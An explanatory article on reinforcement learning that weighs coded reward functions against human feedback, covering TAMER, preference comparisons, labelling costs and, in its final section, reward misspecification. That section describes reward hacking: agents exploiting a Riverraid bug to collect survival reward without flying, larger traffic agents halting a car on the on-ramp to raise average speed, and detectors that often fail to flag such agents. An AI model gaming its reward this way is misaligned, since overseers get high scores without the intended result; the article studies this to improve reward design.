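# Weighing human feedback against a coded reward function in reinforcement learning

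## What are a coded reward and human feedback, and how do they differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and it has two main sources. A programmer can write a reward function before training starts, such as one that returns a game score or automatically checks an answer. Or people can watch what the agent does and judge it by pressing a button for "good" or "bad", giving a rating, or picking the better of two attempts. Some systems use both, and their designers have to decide how much weight to give each, especially when the two conflict.

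### The vocabulary, on one small task

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car starts in a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of one of them. Its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so it has to back up the opposite hill first and rock to and fro until it has enough momentum.

The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, here the car's position and velocity. The *actions* are to accelerate in either direction or leave the engine off. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) uses a version of the task in which the entire coded reward is −1 for every step that does not end at the goal, with nothing about hills or momentum.

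Researchers write a task like this as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which is why older papers call the coded reward "MDP reward". An MDP consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, the reward function R and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much future rewards count. The *return* is the discounted total,

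return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Knox, Setapen and Stone set γ to one, so a run that collects −1 a hundred and twenty times has a return of −120, and maximising return means arriving as soon as possible. With γ = 0.99 the same run would have a return of about −70 and a run of 150 steps about −78. A delay of thirty steps would then cost only about eight points.

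The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the car is at the bottom of the valley, and that it will finish in 110 steps if it first backs away from the goal, or in 125 if it first pushes straight at the hill. Then Q is −110 for backing away and −125 for pushing ahead, so backing away is better. The immediate reward is −1 in both cases, so the actions differ only in the rewards that follow, which the agent has to estimate from experience.

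### What a programmer supplies and what a person supplies

A coded reward is also a form of human input. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the fixed reward function as one of the usual ways people specify a task, alongside demonstrating it. A coded reward differs from human feedback in that the programmer writes it before seeing how the agent will behave. A computer then applies the same rule to every step, with little computation and without tiring. The rule can be simple. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the paper's running example, the game's score serves as the reward, and points come so rarely that the game is one of the hardest for reinforcement learning.

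Evaluative feedback is a person's judgement of behaviour that the agent has already shown. In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008), a human trainer watches an agent play Tetris and responds to its moves with positive or negative signals. The agent uses these signals to fit a *model of the trainer*, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer would judge action a in state s, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. This method demands little of the trainer. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the experimenters read the instructions aloud to people from outside computer science, gave them about ten minutes to practise, and then ran a training session of about fifteen minutes.

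A person can also compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better, instead of commenting on single moves. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "evaluative feedback" for comments on single decisions and treat preferences separately. In the broad sense, the term covers both, along with rankings, numerical ratings and written critiques, because in each case someone judges what the agent has done. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit readily into statistical models of choice. They are also easy to make. A coach can tell which of two attempts was better without being able to match either, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

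### Turning comparisons into a reward

A comparison yields a choice, whereas a learning algorithm needs a number. The usual bridge is a formula from statistics that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring one to the other depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

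If two complete runs of Mountain Car take 120 and 122 steps and their returns serve as scores, the scores differ by 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. The model therefore predicts that a judge will pick the faster run 88 times in 100. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 times in 100.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so −20 and −22 would give the same prediction, and no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. Liu and colleagues describe this as a matter of identifiability, since the data determine only relative rewards. The scale of the scores does matter. If the programmer doubled every reward in Mountain Car, the best policy would not change, but in the Bradley-Terry model the same doubling raises the prediction from 0.88 to σ(4), about 0.98. The size of a difference in r therefore expresses how consistently people choose one option over the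 other, which isn't quite the same as how much better it is.

To use the formula in training, one collects many comparisons and adjusts r to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The result is a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

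Judges can also compare short clips of behaviour instead of complete runs. *PrefMoE* (2026) applies the formula to such clips by adding up the rewards of the steps in each one, and it allows the judge to call a tie. If two Mountain Car clips are equally long and the car reaches the top in neither, the coded reward gives both the same total, so it would predict that either clip is equally likely to be preferred. A person who understands the task will prefer the clip in which the car swings higher. A reward model fitted to such choices can therefore pick up signs of progress that the coded reward lacks. However, comparing clips of equal length cannot show whether the model's reward for every step is too high or too low by the same amount, and in a task that ends at the goal, such an error can change the best policy. For example, adding 2 to the reward for each step of Mountain Car turns −1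 into +1, which makes it best never to reach the goal.

Two methods now dominate the training of language models, and both treat the user's prompt as the state and the model's response as the action. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a policy to score highly on a reward model fitted to human judgements. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the reward is 1 if the response equals the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program may run tests. RLVR therefore uses a coded reward, as Mountain Car does with its −1 per step.

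### Poor yet flawless, rich yet flawed

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes MDP reward as "poor yet flawless" and human reinforcement as rich in information yet flawed, and concludes that the two signals complement each other.

"Poor" means that each reward carries little information. Their example is chess, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a stalemate or any move that does not end the game. A brilliant move and a blunder in the opening both earn 0. The signal is sparse because rewards that distinguish good play from bad are rare, and delayed because the agent must wait until the game ends and then work out which moves led to the result.

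Human reinforcement is rich because the trainer has already partly worked out an action's long-term effect. Someone watching the car back away from the goal knows that this builds momentum and can approve of it within a second or so. That approval resembles a rough estimate of Q more than it resembles R, so an agent can act on it without looking ahead. This is why TAMER chooses the action with the highest Ĥ value. It also fits the early experiments, in which agents with human trainers improved faster at first than agents learning from the coded reward, but sometimes settled at a lower level. Trainers may give feedback only now and then, but each piece helps distinguish good actions from bad ones. Their feedback can also reflect mistakes, boredom and low standards.

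Knox and Stone call MDP reward flawless by definition, not because coded rewards have been observed to work well. Together with the transition probabilities, the reward determines which behaviour counts as optimal. Within the formalism, a reward function cannot be wrong about the task, because there is no task apart from it. Suppose the car's owner also cared about fuel. A policy that burns twice the fuel to arrive one step sooner is still the optimal policy of the MDP as written. The owner can complain that the programmer wrote down the wrong MDP, but that complaint relies on a preference outside the MDP.

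Calling a trainer's judgement flawed requires a standard, and in the 2010 experiments that standard was the coded reward. A way of combining human feedback with the coded reward counted as a success if the agent collected more MDP reward in total, or performed better at the end, than it would with either signal alone. Knox and Stone restricted the formal problem to tasks with a performance measure fixed in advance so that experiments would be possible. They expected human training to be useful without such a measure too, for instance when somebody teaches a household robot. In that case there may be no coded reward, and so no standard by which to call the owner's wishes flawed.

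Coded rewards are often sparse and human judgements often informative, but this is an empirical pattern that can change from task to task. Which of the two is flawless, by contrast, depends on a prior decision about what defines the task.

### Three stances

Researchers have made that decision in three ways, and a single disagreement in Mountain Car shows how they differ. Suppose the quickest route to the goal has the car hit the barrier at the far end of the track, and the trainer presses "bad" each time.

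If the coded reward defines the task, the agent should end up hitting the barrier. The trainer's signals can help it learn to use momentum sooner, but they should not alter what it does once it has learned the task. Knox and colleagues took this position in 2011, when they let MDP reward determine optimal behaviour and required that the trainer's influence not change the set of optimal policies in the long run.

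If human judgement defines the task, the barrier is off limits and a slower run that avoids it is better. TAMER on its own works this way, since it uses no coded reward. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) lists users' ability to decide which behaviour is correct as one of the benefits. Preference-based reinforcement learning, whose best-known descendant is RLHF, rests on the same premise. No reward function is given, so the agent has to learn one from people's choices (*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, 2026). Knox and Stone appear under both stances, which suggests that the stance depends on the set-up rather than on who the researchers are.

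Both signals may also be imperfect guides to the *true objective* of the people responsible for the car, perhaps that it should reach the top soon and in one piece. The −1 per step is then a *proxy reward*, a stand-in that accounts for speed but not damage. The trainer's presses are evidence about the same objective, but they can also mislead, since the trainer may have mistaken a harmless bump for a crash. Liu and colleagues similarly describe human feedback as partial observations of an underlying utility function, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that reward models approximate what people prefer, not the true reward, which nobody observes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends automatic checks wherever a task allows them, because they are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". That condition holds automatically if the coded reward defines the task,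 but if the reward is only a proxy, someone has to find out whether it holds.

The choice of stance affects how to weight the two signals. For example, a common technique is to let the trainer's influence fade as training goes on. If the coded reward defines the task, fading is a safeguard because it prevents the trainer's errors from distorting the final policy. If the human defines the task, fading would gradually erase the objective. If both signals are evidence, whether to fade the feedback depends on how often the trainer is right and how much the coded reward leaves out, both of which have to be estimated.

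## When does human feedback make an agent learn faster?

An agent needs trials to learn a task, whether human feedback or a coded reward defines it. Human feedback can reduce the number of trials a hundredfold or barely at all. Much of the benefit depends on how well the coded reward already separates good actions from bad ones, and on how the time and resources a trial takes compare with a few seconds of a person's attention.

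### Credit assignment, and ten choices in a row

When the coded reward arrives only at the end, as in chess, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions were responsible for it. This problem is called *credit assignment*.

Reinforcement learning algorithms work out which moves lead to losses over many games. Moves that tend to precede losses end up with lower Q values, starting with those near the end of the game and gradually reaching earlier ones. This only works if some games end differently from others, because an agent that loses every game has no basis for preferring one move to another.

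Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) argue in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that human feedback largely removes the credit assignment problem. For example, a trainer who plays checkers can object to a bad move as soon as the agent makes it, even if the agent loses no piece at the time. Because the trainer has already thought about the consequences, the agent only has to predict the trainer's verdict, which is supervised learning (fitting a function to labelled examples). Knox and colleagues call the argument a conjecture, and it can hold only as far as the trainer can foresee the consequences of a move.

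A toy task shows how large the saving can be. An agent must choose left or right ten times in a row. A wrong choice ends the episode with a reward of 0, and ten correct choices earn a reward of 1. If the agent guesses at random, it gets all ten right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so it needs 1,024 episodes on average to see its first nonzero reward. Until then, all its Q estimates stay at zero.

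If a trainer says "right" or "wrong" after every choice, each failed episode exposes one mistake, and the agent then knows the correct choice because there are only two options. It can make at most ten mistakes, so it succeeds by the eleventh episode. On average it needs six episodes, because half of its first guesses are correct. With twenty choices, random search takes 1,048,576 episodes on average, while an agent with a trainer takes at most 21.

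This comparison overstates the trainer's advantage, partly because the coded reward is so poor. If the programmer subtracted a point for the choice that ends an episode, an agent that never repeated a punished choice would also finish within eleven episodes, without a trainer. The number of episodes that human feedback saves depends on the reward function it is compared with.

The trainer in the example also never errs. If each label is right only 80% of the time and the agent collects one per choice, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11. Suppose instead that the agent collects five labels on each choice and follows the majority. The majority is right if at least three of the five are:

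P(majority right) = 10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.942.

All ten majorities are then right with probability 0.942¹⁰, or about 0.55. With eleven labels per choice, each majority would be right with probability 0.988, and all ten with probability 0.89. So unreliable feedback can raise the number of labels needed from ten to more than a hundred, which is still small compared with a thousand episodes. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a trainer has the wrong idea about the seventh choice, asking the same person eleven times won't help.

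### How TAMER uses a trainer's signals

TAMER, the early method in which an agent fits a model Ĥ of its trainer, applies the conjecture. At every time step, the agent does the following.

1. It reads h, the trainer's signal since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it computes error = h − Ĥ(s, a) for the action it has just taken, and adjusts the model to shrink the error.
3. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

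Knox and Stone used a linear model in their 2009 experiments, so Ĥ is a weighted sum of features f that describe the state and action. The adjustment is

w ← w + α × error × f,

where w holds the weights and α is a small step size. If the model predicts 0.2 and the trainer presses +1, the error is 0.8. With α = 0.1 and a single feature of value 1, the prediction rises to 0.28. It also rises for every other situation that shares the feature, which is how one button press can teach the agent about states it has never visited.

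The agent ignores silence, because a trainer who sends no signal may have looked away, or may have stopped because the agent is already good enough. It also doesn't explore deliberately. If the trainer keeps punishing the action with the highest predicted feedback, that prediction eventually falls below another action's, and the agent tries that action instead. This fails when there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about. Ĥ only has to rank the actions in the same order as the trainer's signals do, not reproduce the signals exactly.

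People react slowly, which creates a small credit assignment problem. A Tetris agent places less than one piece a second, so the trainer has time to judge each placement. In the Mountain Car experiment, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so the car had already taken several more actions by the time a trainer pressed a key. Knox and Stone spread each signal over recent steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. For Mountain Car, they assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The step before it covers 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second window, so it gets a quarter of the credit. The two steps before that get three eighths each. The agent then makes a single update, using the features of these steps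 weighted by their credit.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, each doing two practice runs before a third that counted. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for other learners.

| Learner | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
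| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search (CE+RL) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

After three games, the TAMER agents were far ahead of all the others. The two methods that eventually performed best had learned nothing after several hundred games, but one of them, the genetic algorithm, went on to clear nearly nine thousand times as many lines per game as the TAMER agents. The TAMER agents stopped improving at about the time their trainers stopped giving feedback. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could get the agent to play any better.

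Mountain Car allows a closer comparison, because the human-trained and autonomous agents used the same kind of model over the same kind of features. Nineteen people trained TAMER agents, which Knox and Stone compared with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates Q from the coded reward. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do as well as possible over three episodes and another over twenty. On average, the TAMER agents beat the three-episode version throughout and the twenty-episode version for the first five episodes, after which they and the twenty-episode version performed about equally. The agents of the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those of the five worst fell somewhat behind the twenty-episode one. Knox and Stone concluded that human-trained agents perform better in the short term, but that well-tuned autonomous agents reach higher peak performance after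 many more trials.

The episode counts exclude the trainers' practice runs and the episodes used to tune Sarsa(λ), which took fifty or more rounds of testing parameter values. These extra episodes matter little in a simulator, but with a physical car, the tuning would have been a bigger burden than the learning.

### Judging a small share of the experience

A TAMER trainer has to watch while the agent learns. That is feasible when learning takes a few minutes, but agents built on deep neural networks often need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to train such agents with only a few human judgements. People compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, a reward model learned from their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and a standard algorithm trained the policy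 on the predicted rewards. All three processes ran at once, so the clips showed the agent's current behaviour.

Unlike a TAMER agent, this agent maximises return, so it still has to assign credit. This is easier than with a sparse reward because the reward model scores every step. The amount of human work no longer depends on how long training lasts.

To measure performance, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that had a coded reward and hid that reward from the agent. People answered 700 queries for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each query took three to five seconds, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human work. People judged under 1% of the agent's interactions according to the preprint, and about 0.1% according to the abstract in the conference proceedings. A rough calculation for Atari gives at most about 0.5%, since 5,500 queries with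 two 25-step clips each cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million training steps.

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the coded reward. The experimenters also had a program answer the queries by checking which clip scored higher on the coded reward. With 1,400 of these labels, agents did slightly better than those that received the reward directly. The program's labels added no information about the task to what was in the coded reward, so the gain must have come from the form that information took. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high score.

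On one robot task, Ant, human labels worked better than labels a program generated from the coded reward, because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The coded reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than training directly on the coded reward, at least when the algorithm was A3C. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, whereas the human judges favoured any progress towards overtaking. The coded reward was hard to learn from but still usable, since another algorithm, DQN, learned about as much from it as the agent trained on human labels did.

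In the other Atari games, human labels usually worked about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer program labels. In Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout, the agent never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even with the program's labels. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the wins on Ant and Enduro are weak evidence at best.

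Christiano and colleagues aimed to save human time rather than trials, and their Atari agents still trained for 50 million steps. TAMER does the opposite, using a great deal of the trainer's attention to reduce the number of trials. For some behaviours, the two kinds of reward can hardly be compared. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in under an hour, but that task had no coded reward.

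### What a label costs and what a trial costs

Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing for one Atari agent cost about $25, and that five hours of labelling, enough for about 5,000 labels, would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. On those figures, a label cost about 0.7 cents, as much as 14,400 simulated steps, or about sixteen minutes of play. A label therefore saved money only if it reduced the agent's training by more than that many steps.

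At those prices, letting the agent guess is cheaper than paying a trainer in the ten-choice task. Random search takes about 2,000 steps, since most episodes end after one or two choices, while ten labels cost as much as 144,000 steps. With twenty choices, the trainer is cheaper, because random search takes about 2.1 million steps and twenty labels cost as much as 288,000. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the number of steps random search needs doubles with each extra choice.

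The balance shifts toward human feedback much sooner with physical machines. Knox and colleagues point out that a faster processor doesn't help a robot that acts ten times a second collect ten thousand samples any sooner. Such a robot would need 24 minutes to produce 14,400 steps, while a person needs a few seconds to compare two clips. Some trials also do damage, so nobody can let a car learn to drive on mountain roads through repeated crashes.

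The minimum-wage estimate is probably low for work with volunteers in a laboratory. In *GUIDE* (2024), 50 people without special training rated agents in real time, and each received $20 for a session with ten minutes of feedback. Software may be cheaper. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (2026), a model that interprets images replaces the human judge, and 960 requests cost about $7.20, or 0.75 cents each. That is almost exactly the 2017 estimate for a human label, but each request covered seven images and required no recruitment.

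### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Counting labels is a poor way to measure human effort, because some take much longer than others. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) timed two kinds of labelling in a car-racing game. Marking a single step as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.66 seconds on average, and comparing two clips took about seven. The best model trained on single-step labels needed 2,205 of them, and the best trained on plain comparisons needed 500, which took about an hour in both cases. Beyond the first twenty minutes of labelling, comparisons produced clearly better driving than single-step labels for the same time spent.

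A reinforcement learning agent with access to the game's coded reward drove even better, with a mean return of about 2,800, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The agents with human feedback spent no steps on the grass while learning, because they trained inside a learned simulator. The hour of labelling doesn't include the 600 recorded drives the experimenters needed to build the simulator. Most of the feedback came from one person.

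In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) tried to get more out of the human ratings from *GUIDE*. They turned every ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, into 45 comparisons, treating small differences as ties. A reward model fitted to these comparisons worked better than one fitted to the raw ratings, provided the person had given good feedback. The comparisons add no information to the ratings, but each one uses two ratings given within five seconds of each other, before the person's standards had time to shift. When Ji and Chen pooled the reward models of all the participants, agents in the more complex tasks outperformed agents trained with a dense reward designed by experts. This is evidence that feedback can work better than a carefully coded reward. It is weaker evidence that feedback takes less effort, because the pooled models used 500 minutes of human attention per task.

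The gains in other robotics results look larger because the baseline is weaker. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) took its feedback from the brain signals of 12 people watching a robot. Agents with only a sparse coded reward succeeded about 0% of the time late in training. Agents with a dense coded reward reached 54%, with very large variation between runs, and agents with brain-signal feedback came close to that. In the surgical experiment, a sparse reward alone gave 12.3% success and the image model's feedback gave 75.2%. These figures show that agents learn better from an informative signal than from one with almost no information, so a programmer who can write a good dense reward has less to gain from feedback.

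The format of the feedback mattered in the surgical tasks too. The image model identified which phase of the task the robot had reached and when it first got there. In a separate test, average success fell from 84.2% to 76.8% when the model gave a single score instead. A rough coded reward can also help when labels are scarce. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task. PEBBLE, which learns its reward from comparisons alone, performed poorly with so few, while a learner that began with a hand-written approximation of the reward learned faster and succeeded more often.

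Evidence from robots that work alongside people is still limited. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty studies from 2020 to 2025. It lists ten pilots with fewer than 25 participants and only five larger studies, and even in those the participants did not represent the robots' eventual users.

### When feedback saves little

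Human feedback adds little when the coded reward already scores each action soon after it happens. Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks have rewards like this, based on distances, positions and velocities at every step. On these tasks, 700 human labels mostly brought the agent to the level it would have reached with the coded reward alone. Feedback also adds little when trials are cheap to run, because even an inefficient search may cost less than a person's time.

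The trainer also has to see what matters to the objective. The standard versions of those robot tasks penalise large torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. If torque had mattered to the true objective, no number of comparisons would have taught the agent to limit it. Comparisons also cannot convey consequences that appear after the clip ends, unless the trainer can foresee them.

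Labels must carry over to situations that nobody judged. The ten-choice task needs only one correct label per choice, but a task with a million unrelated states would need a million labels. TAMER and the reward models need far fewer because similar situations usually require similar actions. If the model treats two states as similar but they require different actions, a label on one can make the agent perform worse in the other.

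Feedback also stops helping when the trainer can no longer tell better behavior from worse. This limit can be above the trainer's own skill. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which agents trained with Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of the method, ended up playing better than their trainers. The Tetris trainers, however, reached their limit within five games, at a level that other programs went on to exceed by a factor of thousands. For tasks like that, Knox and Stone proposed using human feedback early and the coded reward, where one exists, for fine-tuning.

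## How do coded rewards go wrong?

When a coded reward is only a proxy for the true objective, an agent can score highly on the reward but fail the objective, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider the name unfair to the agent, which has correctly optimised the flawed function it was given.

### Four kinds of fault

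A programmer can leave something that matters out of the reward function. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that includes progress towards the destination but not the passengers' experience. A car trained on it may accelerate and brake hard, because smooth and rough trips receive the same reward.

A reward function can also include the right considerations but weight them wrongly. In an invented example, a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 10 points in a collision. On a 50-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 25 − 10 = 15 points, while a car that stays parked earns 0, so the crash scores higher. Knox and colleagues made this comparison for nine published driving rewards, and the crash scored higher in seven.

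An agent can sometimes raise a measurement without improving the thing it stands for. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and rewarded them for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they collected the survival reward without flying anywhere.

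Finally, a check can reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming task that requires adding support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails. If a check like this were used as a training reward, such a solution would earn no more than an empty submission, and the agent could improve its score only by guessing the required name.

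### Nine proxies and increasingly capable agents

By 2022, researchers had reported many cases of reward hacking but had not systematically studied when it occurs. Pan and colleagues chose a true reward for each of four simulations, wrote nine proxies, trained agents on the proxies and scored those agents on the true rewards.

In the traffic simulation, the agent controls some of the cars on a road with simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulation, it tightens, relaxes or keeps social distancing rules each day, based on test results from a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulation, every five minutes it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth simulation is Riverraid.

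Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy and the true reward give different weights to the same considerations. In *ontological* misspecification, the two rewards use different considerations to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by velocity instead of commuting time. This category also includes proxies that omit a consideration. In *scope* misspecification, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

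| Simulation | Proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses velocity instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
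| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those cases the drop was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues called a *phase transition*.

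The clearest case is a motorway on-ramp, where the proxy rewarded average velocity. Agents with small networks slowed the motorway traffic slightly and merged. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine cars drive at 25 metres per second while a tenth merges at 10, for an average of 23.5. If the tenth car stops instead, the others can drive at 30 and the average rises to 27, but the tenth car never reaches its destination. The smaller agents' behaviour gave no sign of this outcome, so a designer who tested only those agents would have had little warning.

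Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in other ways. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that underweights smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Larger networks had not exposed this flaw, so a "No" in the table doesn't mean the proxy is safe. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent a better view of the epidemic but also lowered the true reward slightly.

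Greater capability sometimes helped. With the penalty for shooting, larger Riverraid agents flew more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised their game score, the true reward in that case.

Some of the failures depend on whose objective counts as the true one. In the COVID simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It failed only because the true reward also counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see a reason. In the glucose simulation, the larger agent reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the treatment costs more overall if it takes more than about 4,200 extra units to prevent one visit. They counted the treatment as a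 failure for a patient who has to choose the cheapest plan, but a patient with good insurance might well prefer it.

Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward is not a reliable way to catch a bad one. In most of these cases the two correlated, even for fully trained agents, and reward hacking still occurred. Only pairs with very high correlations seemed to be free of it. Pan and colleagues also tried automatic detectors, which scored each agent by comparing its choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. A detector should score a problematic agent higher than an acceptable one, and guessing would achieve this half the time. Every detector they reported in detail succeeded less than 60% of the time on at least one of five tasks.

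### How people write reward functions

Pan and colleagues built errors into their proxies on purpose. Knox and colleagues instead studied the errors people make when they are trying to write a good reward function. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten closely, mostly by writing to their authors.

At least 13 of the 19 papers used *reward shaping*, which adds extra terms to the reward to speed up learning. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, and one penalised it for changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping, and none explicitly separated the shaping terms from the reward that defined the task.

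The two driving rewards that scored a parked car above a crash failed a stricter test. Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the reward function rated its driving no better than staying parked. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the break-even point satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes),

where G is the return for a trip. In the invented example, raise the penalty for a collision from 10 points to 100. A safe arrival now earns 50 points, a crash halfway earns 25 − 100 = −75, and staying parked earns 0. The equation gives p = 0.6. A car that crashes on four trips in ten, or once every 100 kilometres, therefore scores as well as one that never leaves.

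None of the nine published reward functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for such a driver. Their estimate is rough, because they multiplied the accident rate of all drivers of that age by 37. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Even so, a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

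One argument for mild penalties is that an agent that drives badly may learn never to move if each crash brings a heavy penalty. Knox and colleagues reply that the task should determine the acceptable level of risk, regardless of how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting with a small penalty as an explicit, temporary form of shaping and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

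Eight of the research teams described how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error. They wrote a function, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the function until they were satisfied. The practice extends beyond driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

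Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write reward functions. In their task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Each participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough for any of the available algorithms to learn from, but 97% of the participants added some form of shaping.

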